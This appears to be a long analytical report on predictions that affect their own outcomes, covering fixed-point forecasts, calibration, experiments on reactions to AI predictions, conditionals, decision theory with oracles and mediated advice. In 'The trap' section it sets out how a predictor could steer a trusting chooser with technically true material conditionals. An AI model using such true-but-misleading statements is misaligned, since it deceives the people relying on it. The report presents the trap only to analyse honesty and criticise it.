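Economists discussed a version of this problem long before the forum did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false (cited in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). For example, if a forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive, farmers may plant more of it and bring the price down.

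Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a mathematical argument, and Herbert Simon gave a similar one about election polls that year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the economic version. A forecaster announces a price *P*, suppliers adjust their expectations, and the actual price turns out to be *R*(*P*). To be right, the forecaster must announce a price *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. Such a price always exists if a small change in the forecast never makes the actual price jump (*R* is continuous) and the actual price stays within fixed limits (*R* is bounded).

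Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works for a forecast of a single number between 0 and 1. Let *f*(*p*) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets after a forecaster announces the share *p*. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. Since this difference changes without jumping, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

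Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help an underdog, so after a forecast of *p* she gets *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If a pollster announces 60%, she gets only 50%. If the pollster corrects for this by announcing 50%, she gets 55%. Only a forecast of 53⅓% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533… = 0.533….

The honest pollster in this example steers the election even if it doesn't want to, because keeping quiet leaves the candidate on 60% and publishing the only correct forecast moves her to 53⅓%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that there is only one fixed point, or correct forecast, if changing the forecast always changes the result by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in the forecast. This follows from a theorem of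 Stefan Banach. In this example the fraction is a half.

Strictly speaking, the continuity argument doesn't apply to real electorates, because votes come in whole numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, and the candidate gets 800 votes minus half the forecast number, rounding the half down. A forecast of 533 votes gives her 534, and a forecast of 534 gives her 533. No exact forecast is correct, but these two are off by only one vote. The pollster could avoid this error by announcing "533 or 534", provided voters react to that much as they would to either number.

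A more serious difficulty for human forecasters is knowing how people will react to the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know every equation in it, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast might therefore exist even if no human could find it, but an omniscient predictor could.

Palacio-Vera uses a different model, in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be jammed. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors joining a bank run. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the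 forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. Hermits differ from contrarians in this report's sense because they react against what they expect the crowd to do, not against a prediction about themselves.

Later work also found limits to the 1954 result. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public predictions in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

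### A bank run with three true forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with more than one correct forecast. A newspaper's AI announces the probability *p* of a run on a certain bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when the part after the minus sign is zero, which happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

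| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Suppose the newspaper starts with a wrong forecast and keeps replacing it with the probability that the last forecast produced. A forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, and further revisions lower it towards 10%. A forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%, and further revisions raise it towards 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable because small errors near them shrink with each revision, while the forecast of 60% is unstable because small errors near it grow.

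Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of *f* there, which is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1.

Stability matters to a forecaster that has to learn from its mistakes, but much less to one that knows *f* and speaks once, because the 60% forecast is just as correct as the other two. If the chance of a run would be 30% with no forecast, a forecaster that announces 10% tells the truth and makes the bank safer. Announcing 90% would also be truthful, but it would make a run more likely. Which true prediction a forecaster should announce is a separate question.

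When a forecast affects the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues count it as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes given that it has made that forecast. They argue that otherwise the announced probability could be far from the real one, and nobody could safely rely on it.

### Why the theorem does little for one chooser

An omniscient predictor could use the fixed-point argument to tell 1,000 voters how many of them will support a candidate. The number can be correct even though the predictor knows exactly how each voter will vote. But the argument does little to help it tell one contestant which of two boxes she will choose.

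The theorem requires intermediate forecasts. The pollster can move gradually from 50% to 60%, but there is no forecast halfway between "you will take A" and "you will take B". A contrarian does the opposite of whichever prediction they hear, so neither can be true.

Announcing probabilities doesn't solve this, because the chance that a rebel like Bob picks A jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast for A reaches 50%. If a contestant instead spins a wheel that makes her chance of picking A exactly 1 − *p* after a forecast of *p*, a forecast of 50% matches the wheel's odds. But a predictor that knows where the wheel will stop doesn't think A is 50% likely. It can truthfully say that the wheel gives A an even chance, but that describes the wheel and doesn't predict her choice.

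Under the continuity condition, an omniscient predictor's probability forecasts can't influence a single choice. The predictor knows what the contestant would do after hearing each forecast, so it must give A a probability of either 0 or 1 in each case. A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so *f* must be 0 for every forecast or 1 for every forecast, and the contestant would do the same thing whichever probability she heard.

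The chooser might still be easy to steer. If she does whatever the predictor says she will do, either of two predictions would come true if made, and the predictor can find them by checking each possible prediction. But it can't use the theorem to guarantee that there is at least one such prediction for every chooser.

### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo proves that a forecaster whose forecasts influence outcomes can efficiently learn to pass a large set of calibration tests. A calibrated forecaster who often says "30%" finds that the event happens on 30% of those occasions. The tests can check the forecasts within groups of cases as well as overall. The proof needs no continuity assumption, so it holds however abruptly people react, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction in advance.

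The method starts with practice rounds, in which the forecaster announces forecasts and sees what happens. One algorithm Perdomo uses, called K29, works roughly as follows:

1. It records each past forecast and how far the outcome was above or below it.
2. For each forecast it could make now, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to forecasts and circumstances like the present ones.
3. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high. The algorithm looks for a forecast where the total is zero. If even a forecast of 1 has a total of at least zero, it announces 1, and if even a forecast of 0 has a total of at most zero, it announces 0.
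4. After the practice rounds, the forecaster picks one of them at random for each new case and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

This works because the total in step 2 varies smoothly with the candidate forecast, even if the audience's reaction changes abruptly. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of practice rounds.

Perdomo gives an example of why the forecaster may need to randomize. Suppose an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can toss a coin and announce either 50% or a number slightly above it. The event then happens about 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% after the second, so the forecasts are right on average. The errors nearly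 cancel in any test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly alike.

The same trick would work on Bob. If the machine chooses at random between forecasting 50% and slightly under 50%, Bob refuses half the time and complies half the time. Its forecasts average about 50%, which matches his behaviour overall, although he defies each one.

This is an achievement for a forecaster judged on its record, but it doesn't make any one forecast true. An omniscient predictor that tells Bob "50%" already knows what he will do next. In Perdomo's example, a predictor that knew the reaction would know that each announced probability was a point too high or too low, and choosing between two such forecasts by coin toss doesn't make either accurate.

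Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In the same example, forecasts near 50% explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any fixed forecast could have. If the forecaster announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01. That forecast is also off by one percentage point, but it makes the event almost certain not to happen and leaves everyone much better informed.

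### What people do when someone predicts their choice

Experimenters have tested how people react to a predictor, though never to an omniscient one. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem as part of studies with 1,305 people. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. They chose without knowing the prediction.

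In the first study, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in it. In the second, 42–45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with about 15% with a random mechanism. The AI was not really predicting anything. People who took one box and people who took both had similar beliefs about its accuracy, so those beliefs can't fully explain their choices.

These results complicate the comparison between speaking and silence, because knowing that a predictor is there may change someone's choice even if it says nothing. The baseline for steering is therefore what she does when she knows about the predictor and it stays silent, rather than what she would do if she had never heard of it.

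In their final study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds and revealed the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and always predicted both for others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The researchers describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But participants whose AI always predicted both boxes kept finding Box B empty, and it seems at least as likely that more of them learned from this to take the dollar. In the last round, 30.6% of that group still took only Box B.

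Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, told some participants the prediction before they chose. The 754 participants decided how much of a 200-point sum, worth £2, to give to a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, income and religiosity to predict a range for each person's gift. Those who were told the prediction read a statement such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

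Hearing the prediction made people less generous, but on average it did not make them stray significantly further from the predicted range. Participants who got a prediction directly from the AI gave 31.5% of the money, compared with 35.8% among those who got none. People who scored high on reactance, a tendency to resist threats to their freedom, gave less than the predicted range. For most people, a prediction this broad could apparently remain true despite a reaction that would have made an exact figure false.

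*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) comes closest to measuring the reaction function directly. In its experiment, an investor could give 10 units of money to a borrower. The experimenters tripled it, and the borrower decided how much of the 30 units to return. An algorithm predicted whether the borrower would return more than 10. Before learning what it had predicted, borrowers had to say how much they would return after each of the two predictions. The answer for the actual prediction determined the payments, so borrowers had a reason to take both questions seriously.

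Bauer and Gill found that disclosing a prediction moved borrowers towards it, even when it was badly wrong about them. They suggest that the prediction anchors what the borrower thinks others expect, and that a borrower who is predicted to be selfish but gets the money anyway can tell himself that the investor doesn't mind. In this version, the borrowers knew that the investor had also seen the prediction, so they were reacting to that as well as to hearing it themselves. The average shift doesn't show how many borrowers would have made both predictions true, which requires returning more than 10 after one and 10 or less after the other.

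Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Hannah and others, in which people took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between pairs of card designs. The experimenters told them that the test had predicted their choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People went against the predictions more often when they thought the accuracy was medium or high. If that pattern held generally, an omniscient predictor would provoke more defiance than a less accurate one. But the participants received a flat payment, so going against a prediction didn't reduce their pay, whereas a contestant who defies a prediction that she will take the better box gives up the better prize.

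## The case for telling the chooser what each option would bring

A predictor that foresees a crash can honestly tell a driver, "If you drive as you usually do, you will crash." The warning is still true if he slows down and gets home safely, because it is not a prediction of how he will drive. The predictor can't honestly tell him "you will crash" if hearing that would make him drive carefully.

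Telling the chooser what each option would bring looks like the obvious way for a predictor to give honest advice. Suppose a contestant has to take one of two boxes, A with $100 in it or B with $1. Before she picks, the predictor says "if you take A you will get $100, and if you take B you will get $1". Her reaction can't make either sentence false, provided that hearing them doesn't lead anyone to change what is in the boxes. The predictor hasn't said which box she will take, so even a contrarian has no forecast to defy. If she took B out of spite, the predictor would have failed to steer her, but it would not have told her anything false.

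The difficulty is that the word "if" can be read in several ways. Depending on the reading, the contestant learns from these sentences either what is in the boxes or almost nothing.

### David at Keilah

The Bible has an old example in *1 Samuel, Chapter 23*, quoted here from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' website. David has just rescued the town of Keilah from the Philistines when he learns that King Saul plans to come after him there. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the citizens will hand him over. God answers "He will come down" and "They will deliver you." David leaves. Saul hears that he has gone and doesn't set out, so the citizens never hand David over.

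As predictions, both answers are false, and a God who knew that David would leave must have known this. Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, explains that the Jesuit theologians of the sixteenth century therefore read them as conditionals:

1. If David stayed, Saul would besiege Keilah.
2. If David stayed and Saul came, the citizens would hand him over.

David asked his questions through an ephod, apparently a divination device that gave yes-or-no answers, so the answers could hardly include an "if". But he was evidently trying to decide whether to stay, and he could easily supply "if you stay" himself. A speaker can presumably leave out a condition that the hearer is bound to add.

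The Jesuits liked this passage because it seemed to show that God has what they called middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. They needed it for a dispute with the Dominicans that began in the 1580s, about how God can control history if people are free. Luis de Molina answered that God arranges our circumstances, knowing what we will freely do in them, but doesn't cause our choices. Molina's God is therefore a predictor that steers people, though mostly without speaking.

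Open theists, who think the future is partly unsettled even for God, read the story differently. ReKnew's *What is the significance of 1 Samuel 23:9-13* (2008) argues that nothing in the text suggests God was certain of the final outcome, let alone that he knew it would be the opposite of what he told David. This reading protects God's honesty by dropping the assumption that he knew what David would do, so it doesn't help an omniscient predictor.

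### The trap

The simplest theory of "if" makes it a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, the theory was integral to the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879, and every logic textbook now includes it. A predictor could abuse it as follows:

1. Box A holds $100 and Box B holds $1. The contestant trusts the predictor and wants the money.
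2. The predictor says "if you take A, you will get nothing."
3. She takes B and gets $1.
4. Since she did not take A, the predictor's sentence is true as a material conditional. It would have been just as true if A had held a million dollars.

The predictor could just as easily have sent her to A by saying "if you take B, you will get nothing." With a hundred boxes, it could send her to any one of them by saying "if you take any other box, you will get nothing." The sentence is true as long as she obeys. A predictor that only had to avoid false material conditionals could therefore send an obedient chooser to any box.

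This reading also brings back the circle that conditionals were supposed to avoid. As a material conditional, "if you take A, you will get nothing" means "either you won't take A or you will get nothing." Since A holds $100, the sentence is true exactly when *r*("if you take A, you will get nothing") = B. It therefore amounts to a prediction that she will take B, which she can falsify by taking A.

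David could have learned nothing about Saul from a material conditional. Because he left, "if David stays, Saul will besiege the city" and "if David stays, Saul will not besiege the city" were both true when read this way.

Philosophers have proposed several other readings, and they give different verdicts on the predictor's sentence.

| Reading of "if you take A, you will get nothing" | Verdict when A holds $100 and she takes B |
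|---|---|
| Material: false only if she takes A and gets something | True |
| Partial: has a truth value only if she takes A | Neither true nor false |
| Evidential: how likely "nothing" is, supposing that she takes A | Depends on whose evidence counts |
| Counterfactual: what she would get if she took A | False |

*Indicative conditionals*, a paper on the logic of assertion, defends the partial reading. On that view, the predictor's sentence is neither true nor false, so a rule against saying anything false would permit it, while a rule to say only true things would forbid it.

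On the evidential reading, we assess a conditional by supposing its first part is true and asking what is then likely. Edgington (1986) argues that we need to think this way because we are not omniscient and face possibilities that may be true for all we know. The natural measure of "If you take A, you will get nothing" is the probability that the contestant gets nothing given that she takes A. This probability is high for the contestant because she trusts the predictor. For the predictor it is undefined, because calculating it means dividing the probability that she takes A and gets nothing by the probability that she takes A, and the predictor knows that both are zero.

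We could ask the predictor to set aside what it knows about her choice and consider only the boxes. The probability of getting nothing from A is then zero, so the predictor shouldn't say the sentence. The evidential and counterfactual readings agree when the boxes are fixed, as they are here, but differ in Newcomb's problem, where the contents depend on a prediction of the choice.

### Is the trap a lie?

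People who accept the material theory have to explain why sentences like the predictor's sound wrong. *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (Jackson 1979) describes the usual explanation, which is that if you are confident the "if" part is false, you should say so, because that is the stronger statement. But this would be poor guidance for a predictor. Instead of "if you take A, you will get nothing", it should say "you won't take A", which might make the chooser take A.

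Jackson thinks the usual explanation is mistaken, although he accepts the material theory. On his account, someone who asserts "if P, then Q" signals that they would stand by the conditional if they learned that P was true. The predictor wouldn't stand by its sentence, because if it learned that the contestant was going to take A, it would expect her to get $100. So it would be giving a false signal by saying something true.

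Roy Sorensen goes further in the abstract of *Lying with Conditionals* (2012), reproduced on PhilArchive. He complains that definitions of lying have relied on plain statements such as "The dog ate my homework." He holds that conditional probability governs when we can assert a conditional, and that its truth value matters little to whether we assert it sincerely. A predictor that sets the trap knows that a person who took A would get $100, but it says the opposite. Since Sorensen takes lying to be insincere assertion, the predictor can't defend itself by pointing out that its sentence was true.

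If the material theory of "if" were correct, an omniscient predictor would presumably know that, and so would know that its sentence was true. It would not have lied on the traditional definition of lying, but it would still have deceived the chooser about the box.

The contestant thinks she is hearing what Adams calls a "deliberative" conditional, one that someone asserts while deciding whether to make its "if" part true. Whoever asserts one is committed to its being true or false independently of that decision. The trap sentence fails this condition because it is true only if the contestant decides against A. An honest adviser has to mean its conditionals as deliberative ones, since a person choosing between boxes has no use for any other kind.

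### Five and ten

The same trap can arise without a speaker. Researchers who study programs that choose by proving things about their own actions call it the five-and-ten problem. A program can take $5 or $10. It can read its own code and takes whichever option it can prove pays more. Let *P* be the pair of material conditionals "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5" and "if the program takes the $10, it gets $0."

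Suppose the program finds a proof of *P*. It takes the $5, since *P* makes that look better. The first half of *P* is then true because the program got $5, and the second half is true because the program did not take the $10.

This is a problem because a proof of *P* exists, although the reason isn't obvious. It follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. The program can prove the first statement, because it can prove that it would take the $5 if it found a proof of *P*, and that this would make *P* true. It can therefore prove *P*. If it reaches that proof before any other that would settle its choice, it takes the $5.

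The program reasoned correctly, and everything it proved is true. Its designers' mistake was to have it treat a material conditional as information about what it would get by taking the $10. The contestant who takes the trap sentence at face value makes a similar mistake, though she is less to blame because someone wanted her to make it.

### Betting on the Yankees

A chooser can also be misled by conditionals she infers from a true prediction. In *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, Chris Leong discusses a betting problem from Joe Carlsmith. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and you have to place one of two bets.

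| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| You bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Betting on the Yankees earns 0.7 on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 0.7. But before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you are going to win. If it says you will win, a bet on the Yankees pays 1 and a bet on the Red Sox pays 2. If it says you will lose, a bet on the Yankees loses 2 and a bet on the Red Sox loses 1. The Red Sox look better either way, so according to the argument Leong is answering, someone who follows evidential decision theory always bets on them and loses nine times out of ten.

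Leong thinks the mistake is to apply the prediction to the bet you don't place. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win, and that you will bet on them if it says "you will win". Then it can truthfully say "you will win", but it doesn't follow that you would also have won by betting on the Red Sox. "If you bet on the Red Sox, you will win" is true here only as a material conditional, and you would lose 1 by acting on it.

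He also describes a bettor to whom the oracle can't truthfully say either "you will win" or "you will lose". The Yankees are going to win, but this bettor would back the Red Sox if told he will win and the Yankees if told he will lose. Bad reasoning about payoffs could lead someone to bet this way, even if he isn't contrary by temperament.

One commenter suggests that the bettor may still have to treat the prediction as correct under both bets, because she doesn't yet know which bet she will make. The commenter argues that this is no stranger than imagining ourselves making choices we won't make, which we already do. That may be right, but it seems to lead back to betting on the Red Sox.

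Another comment is more helpful. If an oracle tells you that your taxi is a minute away, it makes sense to fetch your coat, since the taxi is coming whether you do or not. The prediction "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi" is much less useful. Likewise, the oracle could have said "the Yankees will win." The bet doesn't affect the game, so you could work out that backing the Yankees would earn 1 and backing the Red Sox would lose 1.

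### Is there always a fact to tell?

Counterfactuals are easy for an omniscient predictor when the contents of a box are already settled, or when a game will go the same way whichever side you bet on. They are harder when an option would give someone else a free choice to make. Saul never had to decide whether to besiege Keilah with David inside it, so it is unclear what could make it true that he would have done so.

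Adams considers what could make this conditional true and rejects every candidate. A prediction can be true because it matches a later event, but there was no siege for this conditional to match. Logic didn't require Saul to attack. If causes would have forced him to, he would not have been free in the sense the Jesuits cared about. Saul did intend to attack, and he had the character for it, but a free person can change his mind or act out of character. Adams concludes that we can say only that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city.

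Molina answered that God's intellect is so perfect that he knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Francisco Suárez, a fellow Jesuit, objected that nobody can understand more about a thing than there is to understand, and this objection seems decisive. Suárez proposed instead that each possible person has either the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation or the property of being someone who would not, and that nothing further explains which. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, but admits that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

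Alvin Plantinga relied on the nearest-world account of counterfactuals. On this account, Saul would have attacked Keilah if he attacks it in the world most similar to ours where David stays. Adams replies that overall similarity gives silly results. In the most similar world where David stays, Saul may well leave Keilah alone, because the later history of Israel can then go much as it actually did. If we count only similarity of character, we can say only what Saul would probably have done.

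Part of this dispute concerns conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any *A* and *B*, either *B* would happen if *A* did, or *B* would not happen if *A* did. Suárez relied on it to argue that either Saul would have attacked or he would not have, so one of the two conditionals must be true and God must know which. His Dominican opponent Diego Álvarez replied that denying a conditional means negating the whole of it. "It is not the case that Saul would have attacked" leaves open that he might have and might not have, in which case both of Suárez's conditionals are false. Among modern logicians, Robert Stalnaker defended the principle and David Lewis rejected it.

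Even if the principle is true, it may not help the predictor. In a draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) accepts the principle but considers it indeterminate which way an unflipped coin would have landed, and concludes that nobody can know.

People who think that choices have sufficient causes avoid most of this trouble. If Saul's character and circumstances would have determined what he did, there was a fact for God to know. *God and Counterfactuals* (Postiff, 2025) describes a Calvinist version of middle knowledge that drops Molina's assumption about free will but keeps his claim that God has this knowledge logically before he decrees what will happen. Postiff also lists simpler options, such as that God knows counterfactuals intuitively or knows them only after his decree.

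A predictor with no fact to report about an option that nobody takes can still give odds on what it would bring. It need not feign doubt, as it would in giving odds on the contestant's own choice, because there may be nothing more definite to know. Adams thinks that "Saul would probably besiege the city" was enough for a prudent David to act on. He also considers a butcher who, we would all say, would certainly have sold him a pound of ground beef if he had asked. Adams suspects that either the butcher would only very probably have sold it or his character determined that he would. Either way, a customer could reasonably expect to get the beef.

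But mixing facts and odds can give away a prediction. Suppose the contestant can flip a black coin or a white one, and the predictor knows how the coin she flips will land but has only odds for the other. If it tells her "the black coin would land tails, and the white coin would have an even chance of heads", she can work out that the predictor expects her to flip the black one. She may then flip the white one. To avoid this, the predictor has to give odds for both coins without revealing the result it knows.

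### Acting on news from the future

Suppose the predictor does make a true statement about the future. Whether it helps depends on whether the chooser could have changed what it describes. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, works through a series of such cases from the standpoint of causal decision theory. An oracle has knowledge of the future, and future events cause that knowledge, much as past events cause memories. The chooser should value an act *A* at

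*U*(*A*) = the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of *C*(*w*) × *D*<sub>*A*</sub>(*w*),

where *C*(*w*) is her probability that *w* is the actual world, and *D*<sub>*A*</sub>(*w*) is how good the results would be if she did *A* in that world. News from the oracle changes her probabilities. It doesn't replace the counterfactuals.

In the easiest case, someone offers you a $50 bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so you should take it. Then the oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. On some versions of causal decision theory, you should still use the 50% chance and bet, which Gallow agrees is terrible advice. He argues that betting doesn't affect the coin, so you should hold the result fixed when you consider what would happen if you bet. The bet is then worth −$50, by the same reasoning as in the taxi example.

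In a harder case, a black coin has a two-thirds chance of heads, and a white coin has a two-thirds chance of tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. The oracle says, "The coin you flip will land tails."

It is tempting to conclude that you should flip the white coin, because tails is coming anyway. But the oracle's statement is only about whichever coin you flip. If you flip the white one, you have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed, and you have turned down a bet worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30. If you flip the black one, you lose $90. Let *c* be your probability that you will flip the black coin. Flipping it is worth

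−$90 × *c* + $30 × (1 − *c*) = $30 − $120 × *c*,

and flipping the white coin is worth nothing. The black coin looks better while *c* is below a quarter, and the white coin looks better once *c* is above it. Whichever coin you settle on, you will wish you had picked the other. The oracle has told you the truth and left you worse informed about what to do than the plain odds would have.

Other true statements seem to support whichever option you were already going to pick. Suppose a pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and 90% with it, but armour would cost him his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. If he values his life at 10 and his savings at 1, and *c* is his probability of buying the armour, then buying is worth 9 + *c* and not buying is worth 11 − 9*c*. Buying is better if *c* is above a fifth and worse if it is below, so a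 pauper who is confident about what he will do should do it.

Gallow considers this a fault in causal decision theory, and in the 2021 draft he says that the pauper should buy the armour whatever he expects to do. But he agrees with the theory, against fatalists, that although the pauper knows he will survive, he doesn't know that he will survive *no matter what he does*. If he buys the armour, it will very probably be what saves him. A predictor that wanted to help would tell him his chances of surviving with and without it.

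### Can a sticker change what Santa brought?

Gallow assumes that we can tell what depends on the chooser in these cases and what doesn't. The philosopher Huw Price disagrees with him about what does. According to Gallow, Price's 2012 paper on what Price calls supernatural evidence uses cases like the foretold coin toss to argue for a subjectivist theory of causation, on which you have causal control over past events that are correlated with your choice.

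Gallow illustrates the disagreement with a case from John Roberts. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other coal. You are about to put a decorative sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy. You want the toy. Should you put the sticker on your own gift?

Price and Roberts think that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a decision theory under which you should do it too. Gallow thinks that the sticker makes no difference, so you have no reason to prefer either gift. He asks you to imagine that your sister has the sticker and would have to pay $90 to put it on her own gift. You can see inside both. Whether you see a toy or coal in hers, the $90 would buy her nothing.

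His test is persuasive, though it relies on the onlooker's view of what would happen, which is roughly what Price disputes. Suppose your gift contains coal, and you are going to put the sticker on your sister's. On Price's view, the predictor could apparently truthfully tell you "if you put the sticker on your own gift, you would get the toy", but on Gallow's view this would be false. So even an honest adviser that states only counterfactuals has to take a position on causation to say whether some of them are true.

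### When the oracle foretells a mistake

An oracle can also predict the choice itself. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says that you should still take the $100. The prediction hasn't changed what either option would give you, and knowing that you will do something foolish doesn't make it less foolish. He compares it to knowing you will sleep through an important meeting, which doesn't excuse you for staying in bed.

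If an oracle says you will take the $1 and you follow Gallow's advice to take the $100, either the oracle was wrong or you misremembered what it told you. An omniscient predictor that never lies could therefore say "you will take the $1" only to someone who would ignore Gallow, but it could tell anyone "if you take the $100, you will have $100."

In a more dangerous example from Reuben Stern, you would enjoy smoking, but smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs. The oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke, since you already know the damage will happen. Gallow adds the assumption that almost nothing except smoking could blacken your lungs, and he thinks Stern's advice could then kill you. If you smoke, your lungs will blacken, as the oracle said, but they would have stayed healthy if you had refrained.

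A predictor could truthfully say "your lungs will blacken" to anyone who would react as Stern recommends. If it wanted that person to live, it would do better to say "if you don't smoke, your lungs will stay healthy."

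## The case that a recommendation is honest if following it serves the hearer

A predictor can say "take B" without predicting what the chooser will do or listing what each option would bring, so nothing she does afterwards can make its words false. On most accounts of lying, such advice isn't a lie even when it is insincere, so a rule against lying wouldn't stop the predictor from telling her to take an empty box.

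Game theorists have a stricter test, called the obedience condition. An adviser's rule for deciding what to recommend meets this condition if someone who knew the rule would do best by following the recommendation. Game theorists seldom call such advice "honest", but it is a natural word for it. If a hearer knows exactly how her adviser works and still wants to take its advice, it is hard to see how the adviser has tricked her.

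### When the predictor wants what the chooser wants

Suppose Box A holds $100, Box B holds $1, and nothing anyone says will change that. The predictor wants the contestant to leave with as much money as possible, so it always names the box with more money. She knows this and wants the money too, so when it says "take A", she takes A. The advice is honest and it works, although the predictor hasn't told her what either box contains.

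Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves that if a speaker and a hearer want the same things, and each is doing the best they can given how the other behaves, then no other message would have led the hearer to a better result than the one the speaker sent.

But shared aims don't guarantee that the speaker and hearer will understand each other. Sobel points out that when messages affect outcomes only through the hearer's response, there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker's words carry no information and the hearer ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, since an adviser gains nothing by choosing its words carefully if nobody heeds them. So even a contestant with a friendly predictor has to know that "take A" means A is the better box.

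Some people also do the opposite of what they're advised. If a contestant would take B when told "take A" and A when told "take B", a predictor that wants her to have the $100 would have to say "take B." That advice fails the game theorists' test, because following it would cost her $99, and Searle's test of sincerity, because the predictor doesn't want her to take B. An honest predictor would do better to tell her what the boxes hold and let her choose.

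### Two drivers and a mediator

Advice is harder to give to two people whose interests conflict. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the game of Chicken as an example. In the usual story, two drivers, here Ann and Ben, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

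| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither driver could do better by changing only their own. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, each swerves with probability ⅔, so they crash one time in nine. If Ben swerves with that probability, Ann gets ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 14/3 by swerving and ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 0 = 14/3 by driving straight, so she can't gain by changing.

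Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability ⅓. It privately tells Ann and Ben each what to do. Both know how the mediator picks, and each expects the other to obey.

- If the mediator tells Ann to drive straight, she can infer that it told Ben to swerve. She gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving.
- If the mediator tells Ann to swerve, it is equally likely to have told Ben to swerve or to drive straight. She expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 by obeying, and would expect ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5 by driving straight.

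Ann therefore does best by obeying in both cases, and so does Ben, because the game is symmetric. Each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium where they both randomize. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would average only 4.5. Aumann calls an arrangement like the mediator's a correlated equilibrium.

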